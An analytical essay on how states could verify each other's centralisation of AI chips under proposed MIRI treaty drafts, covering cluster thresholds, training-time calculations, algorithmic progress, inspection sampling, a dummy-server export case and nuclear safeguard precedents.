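# Checking that other states have centralised their AI chips

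## What centralising AI chips means and what other states would have to check

Centralising AI chips means moving a country's larger groups of AI chips into a limited number of facilities that its government has declared to other states and opened to monitoring. This is part of proposals for an international agreement to limit the training of advanced AI systems. Each member state would want evidence that the others had centralised their chips too. Such evidence is hard to provide, because a government that intended to cheat could declare its well-known data centres, admit inspectors, and keep other chips elsewhere.

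No such agreement exists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, have written two draft texts that set out the duty article by article. They expect that superintelligent AI built with present methods would end in catastrophe, and they want governments to prevent it. Any international limit on large-scale training would raise the same checking problem, so people who doubt this forecast still need an answer to it.

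### Why a limit on training leads to the chips

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running AI models. Most are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU); Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another design. Because chips differ in speed, both drafts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

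The earlier of the two texts, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the draft, chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they run workloads together. A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered cluster, which the state must declare. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips, so a third server in the same building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to complete a forbidden training run.

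Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the total count of arithmetic steps. In the later text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft of November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervising runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which they class as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They would prefer to limit what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they would limit the size of the run instead, which is easier to define and measure.

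Chips are easier to monitor than software, which is easy to copy, and outsiders cannot directly measure another country's computation. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, which are expensive and depend on very few firms. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC uses. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI gives this as the reason for controlling AI development mainly through hardware. That control has to start with locating the chips, because with current technology inspectors need physical access to tell whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

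Scher and colleagues reject the idea of registering only new chips as they leave the factory. They seem right, because the danger depends on the absolute number of chips outside monitoring. Production is growing so fast that today's stock will soon be a small share of the total, but a hidden stock large enough for a forbidden run stays large enough however many monitored chips the world adds.

### The duty and its two versions

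Article V, on chips, is nearly the same in both drafts. Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each state must locate every covered cluster on its territory, register it and bring it into a declared site. Owners may keep smaller quantities of chips elsewhere, as long as they do not network them into a covered cluster or move them between sites to defeat monitoring. Splitting up a large cluster to get below the threshold is a breach.

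Much of this centralisation would not require moving chips. A large data centre may stay where it is and in private hands, as long as it accepts monitoring. In Appendix D of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues apply this to sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need tamper-evident equipment and enough physical security to stop anyone carrying chips out. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities. Their owners would still own the chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, and governments might offer subsidised electricity or buy the chips outright. There is no general rule for sizes in between, and whether those chips had to move would presumably depend on whether monitors could secure the building.

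Concentrating AI chips at fewer sites reduces the number of inspectors needed. It also makes a breakout (an attempt to reach a forbidden capability before other states can respond) harder, because chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, as a last resort, to disable.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic given the calendar in Appendix D. Under that calendar, monitoring covers clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents take up to two years, although their owners should have reported them to the national authorities by day 100. Moving chips may also take longer than finding them, since the receiving facilities may have to build more capacity first. A state could therefore miss the treaty deadline for its smallest clusters without bad intent, so other states could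 infer little from the delay, but an undeclared cluster of several thousand chips would be much harder to excuse.

Where the two drafts really differ is over who does the checking.

| | September 2025 treaty draft | November 2025 MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Technical body | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) | Coalition Technical Body |
| Executive council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
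| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus, with a veto for each member |
| Who monitors centralisation | The agency | The parties themselves, with the technical body as coordinator |
| Transfers of chips | The agency must have the chance to observe | The technical body must approve |
| Information on declared training runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |

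The September arrangement resembles the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where one organisation inspects on behalf of all members. For the November version, Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side verified the other's compliance. The United States and China would then not have to accept an international official's verdict on each other, but neither could outvote an obstructive partner. Much would therefore depend on what each country's own intelligence services could discover.

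### What a state finds and what others can believe

Appendix D separates two tasks. First, a government has to find the covered clusters on its own territory, including those whose owners would rather not report them. Other states then have to check that the government neither missed any by accident nor hid any on purpose. Scher and colleagues regard deliberate hiding as the more critical concern, especially between the United States and China.

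A method that helps a government find chips at home may be of little use to foreign inspectors. A government can compel owners to report their chips, demand sales records from distributors, question data-centre technicians and have police officers pose as black-market buyers. Foreign inspectors would mostly be limited to spot checks of sales data and a small number of interviews. Scher and colleagues give police stings no role in the international effort, since stings across a border would raise problems of sovereignty. They rate whistleblowers as more valuable to foreign inspectors than to the national authorities, because someone inside a secret project may have information that the inspectors could not get any other way.

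The underlying difference is that the domestic search relies on the government wanting it to succeed. Other states cannot assume that it does, because the government running the search is the one they suspect.

The IAEA's safeguards on nuclear material distinguish between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares 60 sites, inspectors can test correctness by visiting them and counting the chips, but those visits may reveal nothing about a sixty-first site. To test completeness, they need evidence from elsewhere, such as images of other buildings, sales records that show more chips than the register does, or testimony from someone who worked at an undeclared site. Finding no such evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the search would have turned up a hidden site if there were one.

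Both drafts express reasonable confidence about the largest data centres, whose locations intelligence agencies probably know already. For smaller ones, the commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It* website offers international oversight of the domestic search as a "confidence-building measure", diplomats' term for a step that makes a state's conduct more visible without proving that it complies. The November text drops the phrase and has the technical body coordinate the oversight, but this still doesn't prove compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that centralisation may not give enough assurance if a country purposely undermines its own search. In that case, they would rely on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

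### Why not control the chips remotely, or destroy them

Moving and guarding chips is a crude way to control them. A neater way would be to build controls into the chips, so that they could report their location, prove what they had been computing, or run only with a licence. According to the drafts, such controls would be welcome and might make centralisation unnecessary, but the security of present chips would probably not withstand a determined state.

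Scher and colleagues take their timing estimate from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The estimate is two to five years to develop ideal mechanisms, with weaker but perhaps workable ones available within months. It applies when the opponent is a competent state that may try to break the mechanism in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. After that, replacing the existing stock with new, secure chips might take another four years, while Scher and colleagues hope that refitting old chips could take one or two. The total is three to seven years with refitting, or six to nine with replacement.

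These figures are less well supported than their place in the argument suggests. Both drafts repeat a 2024 forecast of two to five years without a new engineering assessment. They don't shorten it for the time that had passed, and the reason given is that their authors knew of no significant progress in the meantime.

A faster timetable would weaken the case for moving chips more than the case for finding them. The hope of refitting chips within one or two years depends on somebody already tracking them. Owners could refuse to install new firmware, and a state with a secret data centre would have a strong reason to refuse. The MIRI draft does include on-chip mechanisms, as one of several ways to verify what chips are doing at declared sites.

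Destroying the chips would be a more thorough safeguard than centralising them. If states dismantled both the existing stock and the factories, a country that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others ample time to react. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but don't propose destruction, because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI models and think an agreement that requires states to give up less is more likely to be adopted. They would require a shutdown only where inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing. The operator would then have to switch those chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

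That choice relies heavily on verification. Because many working chips remain, a state that breaks out could move quickly, and the others would have to notice quickly. The authors are "optimistic" that strong verification and the will to enforce would be sufficient, but they don't demonstrate this.

### Where the United States and China stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The US and Chinese governments have since begun to talk about AI, though not about where their chips are. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in late September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater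 Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and said another round was due by November.

Trump set limits at once, telling reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not slow down, and that "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres would be a far larger opening than anything then under discussion, and the MIRI draft itself lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

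Before Trump and Xi met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

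The talks produced few public results. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. These accounts describe a meeting of the two presidents and don't mention a separate session of officials under the dialogue's name.

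Appendix C of the MIRI draft describes a hypothetical path to a full agreement. In the first stage, the heads of state make joint declarations and the two countries share limited information about chips. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials and confidentially disclose the locations and capacities of data centres that run high-consequence AI systems. They negotiate on centralising chips in the third. The incident channel and the spoken understanding on military AI correspond roughly to items in the first two stages, but neither government has announced any exchange of data-centre locations or chip counts.

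## How large a hidden cluster would have to be to matter

If the United States and China exchanged chip counts, each would have to decide how large an error it could tolerate in the other's figures. No inspector can account for every chip in a country, and a few missing servers may not matter, but a missing data centre would. Each state therefore needs to decide the size of the smallest hidden cluster that verification must detect, and how soon it must detect it. Both depend on how long a cluster of a given size would take to complete a dangerous training run.

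### The calculation

Training time comes from a simple division:

training time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and roughly twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. This gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip.

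On these assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which supervision begins in the MIRI draft. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and to a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs when the draft appeared.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
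| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |

A thousand hidden chips could break the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, but would need 16 years to match a frontier run. Whether a cluster of that size matters depends on how much computation a dangerous system requires, which nobody knows. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes its limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms available when the agreement starts. MIRI set the limit below the frontier because it could not say how far above the frontier the danger begins.

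The table also assumes that a state starts from nothing, but it could start from an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these are free to download. The MIRI draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, meaning further training of a finished model. Sixteen H100s would pass that limit in 73 days. A cluster small enough to escape declaration is therefore practical for illegally improving an existing model, though poorly suited to building a large one from scratch.

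### The dispute over sixteen chips

The two-year figure is one reason Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller clusters could reach the supervised range within weeks, but finishing a prohibited run on them would be impractical. The researchers also wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and they expected lower limits to be increasingly hard to enforce. They concede that even clusters of 16 are probably too small to monitor reliably.

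A critic on an online forum thought the 16-chip limit was too low. The critic calculated that 16 chips would take about 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic. The critic argued that today's largest models have not caused a catastrophe, so an agreement could safely permit training runs that use less effective computation than those models did. The critic proposed a limit of about 64 chips, aiming for a delay of about 50 years after allowing for a tenfold gain from better algorithms.

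The authors replied that 8-bit arithmetic was the better assumption, which halves the 2,000 years. They said most of the disagreement came from the choice of target, since their own limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. They set it that low partly because better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, by an estimated factor of three each year. At that rate, the critic's tenfold allowance would be used up in about two years, while the agreement might have to last for decades.

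### How fast the line erodes

The threefold estimate comes from work by Anson Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year, but several newer estimates are higher.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest training run able to reach each level of performance on a set of benchmarks had shrunk. The median reduction was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. He expected a twentyfold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post argued that the method was unreliable because results for individual levels ranged from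 barely above one to more than 19,000-fold a year. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, and the commenter agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he reviews the published estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A 10²⁴ FLOP run takes 16 H100s two years. The next table shows how quickly the same chips could train an equally capable model after further progress, at three rates within Ho's interval.

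| Years of progress | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 8 months | 73 days |
| 3 | 3 months | 27 days | 18 hours |
| 5 | 23 days | 3 days | 11 minutes |

Even at a threefold gain a year, a single H100 three years from now could do in 14 months what 16 of them do in two years today. The figure of 11 minutes is not a reliable estimate, though. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gain a year would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that the two models' algorithms do not differ enough to explain that. Ho credits much of the gain to better training data and suspects that some improvements help large runs far more than small ones.

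*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports that suspicion with experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion about large runs is an extrapolation. If it is correct, part of the measured progress came from growing computing budgets and would slow under an agreement that capped them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and test, so a small secret project would struggle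 to make them.

Scher's high figures also measure how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which is narrower than progress towards superintelligence. Catching up often involves distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. A state could use distillation on hidden chips to reproduce what existing models do, but distillation alone wouldn't let it surpass them, and the agreement's main purpose is to stop anyone from surpassing them.

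The MIRI draft bans research into more efficient training, so the rates in the table would apply in full only until the agreement took effect. MIRI imagined that this would take one or two years. That wait could by itself reduce the two-year figure to eight months (after one year of threefold annual gains) or to a week (after two years of tenfold annual gains). About a year has passed since the draft appeared. Once the agreement was in force, how far the line moved would depend on how well the research ban worked, and a single discovery could move it abruptly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

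The choice between 16 and 64 chips matters little compared with these rates. Progress at threefold a year would cancel the difference in fifteen months, and progress at tenfold a year would cancel it in seven. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the line to eight chips as a possible revision, but this would gain less than eight months even at the threefold rate.

### Many small sites in place of one large one

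The calculation so far assumes that a hidden cluster is at a single site. Large training runs have traditionally needed a single site because their chips constantly exchange results over very fast links. Newer methods let each of several sites work on its own share of the data and exchange updates much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community of participants. In slides presenting the work, Kryś and colleagues report that these methods reduce communication between chips by a factor of 1,000 or more.

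That weakens any limit set per site. Eight sites with 16 H100s each would together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, if slow links between them didn't reduce their speed. Matching a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would take about a thousand such sites. The MIRI draft forbids both networks by counting each as a single cluster. But an inspector who found one of the sites would see a permitted number of chips, and the owner could deny any connection to the others.

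MIRI had hoped that the draft's bandwidth limit of 25 gigabits per second would make such networks impractical. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) reports a test of this with a simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has yet attempted. As a result, MIRI added a limit on memory. A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Such an operation would involve tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely to stay secret.

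This result is reassuring about frontier-scale runs, though it comes only from a simulation. It is less reassuring about a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the memory limit raised the number of sites fivefold, from eight to 40, and slow links added some more, a government could staff them with people it trusts. Training across hidden sites may also become easier, since *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient methods.

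Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size again if the memory limit proves insufficient, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. He acknowledges that a lower limit would make the search more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned that sites of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and recommended tracking the chips themselves rather than hoping to detect secret data centres. It therefore seems right to set the target for a country's total number of unmonitored chips rather than for the size of its largest hidden building.

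### How nuclear inspectors set the same target

The IAEA answered the same question for nuclear material by defining a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

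Timeliness goals specify how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of that much material: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fresh form, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched or natural uranium. The differences reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Critics have long argued that the quantities are too large, and the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Still, the agency can use the figures to decide how often to inspect.

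For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be an amount of computation. On the assumptions used above, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 11,700 H100-days, or the work of 11,700 chips for one day. The timeliness goal depends on how many chips a state might be hiding. Inspectors would have 117 days to find 100 chips, 12 days to find 1,000 and just over one day to find 10,000. Under the MIRI draft, states update their registers every 90 days. Between two updates, 130 hidden chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run, while a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 65,000.

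Late detection would also be less useful than it is for nuclear material. Inspectors who discover that a state has diverted plutonium can demand it back and weigh what they receive. A trained model is a set of files, about a terabyte for the largest open models. Barnett describes proving that a state has deleted every copy as an unsolved problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. Other states would therefore have to discover the cluster early enough to act before the training run ended.

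The IAEA has kept the same quantities for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change. A figure for chips would need regular revision because training becomes more efficient. If the danger begins near the 2025 frontier, inspectors might first aim to detect a hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of that size in 19 months. If efficiency then improved threefold a year, after three years 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in seven months, and a search that could rule out only the larger stock would no longer be enough. If the danger begins at 10²⁴ FLOP instead, a few hundred hidden chips would be too many from the start.

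## Registers and inspections at declared sites

A state could keep a hidden stock of AI chips by leaving some out of its declaration, or by declaring them and secretly removing them later. Other states would have to trace undeclared chips through production and sales records. Declared chips would be harder to remove unnoticed, because inspectors would know where each one is supposed to be. Article V of the MIRI draft sets out how inspectors would get this information.

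### What the register contains

Each state sends the technical body a register of the chips in its covered clusters. The register lists their location, type and quantity, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". The type lets inspectors convert a count into H100-equivalents, and the connections indicate whether the chips could train a large model together. Serial numbers let inspectors match each entry to a particular chip. Without them, a state could move the same servers from site to site ahead of the inspectors, and the count at each site would still match the register.

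The words "where available" leave a gap, because a state could claim that some of its chips had no usable number. Inspectors could close it by attaching their own tags. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag for verifying missile treaties that consists of a patch of clear resin full of reflective crystals. The crystals settle in a random pattern that inspectors can photograph but a forger would find extremely hard to copy.

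Inspectors have the most to do on their first visit. In its summary of Scher and Thiergart's verification report, MIRI suggests that they could count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit the building's security and install cameras. All of this needs physical access but no new technology, so it could begin almost immediately.

Other rules in Article V are meant to keep the counting manageable. Every covered cluster might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips over too many buildings, the technical body can require it to use fewer. States should also avoid housing AI chips with other computer hardware. Scher and colleagues compare this with a rule in the 1991 START I treaty that kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites, which made both easier to monitor. They admit that the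 separation is not strictly necessary. Data centres often mix AI chips with other hardware today, and separating them could cost more than it saves.

### When chips move or break

Under the draft, states must update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead. The technical body must approve each transfer and may ask for records of who held the chips along the way. Inspectors must have the chance to watch. For shipments between countries, the sender and the receiver agree on the route and the handover with the technical body. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

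A state could exploit the emergency clause by citing a security threat, moving 5,000 chips overnight and delivering only 4,800. The technical body has to verify afterwards that the transfer took place as reported, but that check would be of little use unless inspectors recounted the whole load on arrival.

Approval could also cause friction, because the United States could in principle use its veto on the Executive Council to hold up a delivery to a Chinese data centre, and China could respond in kind. Article VI reduces this risk by establishing a presumption that transfers between members will go ahead. Read literally, the 14-day rule also covers a single chip sent away for repair, so an annex would presumably have to exempt such cases.

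Broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body has arranged for inspectors to certify their destruction, and owners may not salvage or resell parts without permission. Otherwise, falsely writing chips off would be the simplest way to remove them from the register. If a site with 100,000 H100s wrote off 5% of them each year while they still worked, the state would gain 5,000 unregistered chips a year, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under two and a half days. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a precedent for supervised destruction, with international inspectors on site while states destroyed their declared stockpiles.

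### How many chips inspectors have to examine

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip to test a register. Suppose that a share *d* of the listed chips is missing or fake. A chip drawn at random from the list is then genuine with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* chips drawn at random are all genuine with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

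If 1% of 100,000 registered chips are missing or fake, inspectors who check a random sample of about 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the sample needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the share of chips that are missing or fake. A 99% chance takes a sample about 50% larger.

The sample size needed to detect false entries depends on their share of the register and hardly at all on the register's length. This works well for checking whether a register is broadly accurate. It works less well when the danger comes from an absolute number of chips, because the same number is a smaller share of a longer register and so takes a larger sample to detect. The table shows the sample needed to detect 1,000 false entries in registers of different lengths.

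| Chips in the register | Share that is false | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Inspectors could feasibly check even the longest of these lists. At ten minutes a chip, ten inspectors would need about six working days for 3,000 checks and about three months for 30,000. But detecting 100 missing chips among 10 million would require a sample of about 300,000. That is only 3% of the stock, but checking it would take the same ten inspectors about two and a half years.

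The formula assumes a random sample, which is easy to get wrong because data centres house chips in groups. Each server holds eight H100s, and a cheat who replaces one chip will probably replace the whole server. Suppose 1% of the servers are dummies. Inspectors who open 38 servers and examine all of the roughly 300 chips inside have only a 32% chance of finding a dummy. If they examine one chip in each of 300 servers, the chance is 95%. The same reasoning applies to sites. A state could register 59 sites accurately and put all its false entries in the sixtieth, so inspectors have to sample from the whole register, and the host must not learn in advance which items they have drawn.

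Honest mistakes in the register make inspection results harder to interpret. If clerks have mistyped one serial number in a thousand, inspectors who check a sample of 3,000 will find about three errors even if nobody has falsified the register. They would have to follow up each one, and a state that had removed chips could try to blame the mismatches on typing errors. Finding a false entry therefore starts an inquiry, and the agreement would need to specify how many unexplained entries amount to a breach.

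### Fake servers in an American export case

The formula also assumes that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. If they recognise only half of the fakes they examine, they need a sample twice as large, and if they recognise none, no sample is large enough.

This problem is central to a criminal case in New York, where federal prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China without export licences. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which alleges that the men had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

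In August 2025 the manufacturer sent staff to audit the stock. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, one of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

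The manufacturer is Super Micro Computer, which confirmed its links to the men in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged the company, and it says the alleged conduct broke its own rules. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. The third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, remains at large. Sun's plea makes it much more credible that there was a scheme, but it does not prove every detail of the staged audits or that Liaw is guilty.

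According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the auditors counted 2,107 servers. If the allegations are true, the audit still failed, partly because of who did the checking and who set the terms. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment accuses Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and working with the buyer's executives to manage access. He also allegedly helped to produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its whole order. The Commerce inspection is weaker evidence, because the Department of Justice did not disclose whether the dummies deceived the officer.

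Inspectors under an agreement would have some advantages over these auditors. The alleged fakes stood in warehouses, where nobody expected a server to run. At a declared site, most chips would be installed and drawing power. Inspectors could choose a server, cut it off from outside networks and give it a calculation to finish within a set time. An empty case or an older, slower chip labelled as an H100 would fail. Spare and broken chips can't be tested this way, so inspectors would still need to examine them physically.

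A state has far greater means of deceiving inspectors than a broker does. It might build convincing fake circuit boards or tamper with the software that reports a chip's serial number. Some modern chips can prove their identity with a stored secret key, but MIRI cautions that present designs would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. Inspectors would therefore do better to rely on their own tags and tests than on anything a chip reports about itself.

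### Keeping track between visits

An inspectors' count is valid only for the day they make it. To avoid starting again at every visit, nuclear inspectors try to maintain what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that what they counted is still in place. They fix seals to containers and doors. Some seals have a unique internal pattern, and others record each opening. Cameras in tamper-evident housings take pictures between visits. When the inspectors return, they check the seals, review the pictures and logs, and remeasure where something has changed.

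Seals would be harder to use at a data centre than at a uranium store. Technicians at a large site regularly open racks to replace failed parts, so inspectors would find many seals broken for innocent reasons. They would have to check each one against camera footage and a maintenance log, and they could not assume the operator's log was accurate. It may be more practical to seal only idle or spare chips, let technicians work freely inside the building, and monitor everything that leaves it.

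The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for monitoring what leaves a site. It banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to thirteen years. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets to Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the permitted SS-25, whose first stage was very similar, so the Americans needed to know which missile was inside each container. Inspectors could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. Scher and colleagues point out that the monitoring arrangement did not let inspectors into the vehicles or the plant.

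Because missile stages are metres long, the inspectors could safely ignore workers' bags. A single AI chip would fit in a bag, so monitors at a data centre would have to search people as well as lorries, though not everyone. If they searched one person in ten at random, someone who made a hundred trips with a chip in a bag would almost certainly be caught. Whole servers are heavy and bulky, and independent cameras at the loading dock should show them leaving. Gate monitoring therefore seems well suited to detecting the loss of hundreds of chips, as long as the searchers do not answer to the host government.

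### What happened when inspectors lost track in Iran

This record depends heavily on the host's consent. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, including some at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges and parts Iran had made. Like AI chips, centrifuges are manufactured items that a state can make in one place and install in another, and no later inspection of the declared plants could establish how many had gone elsewhere.

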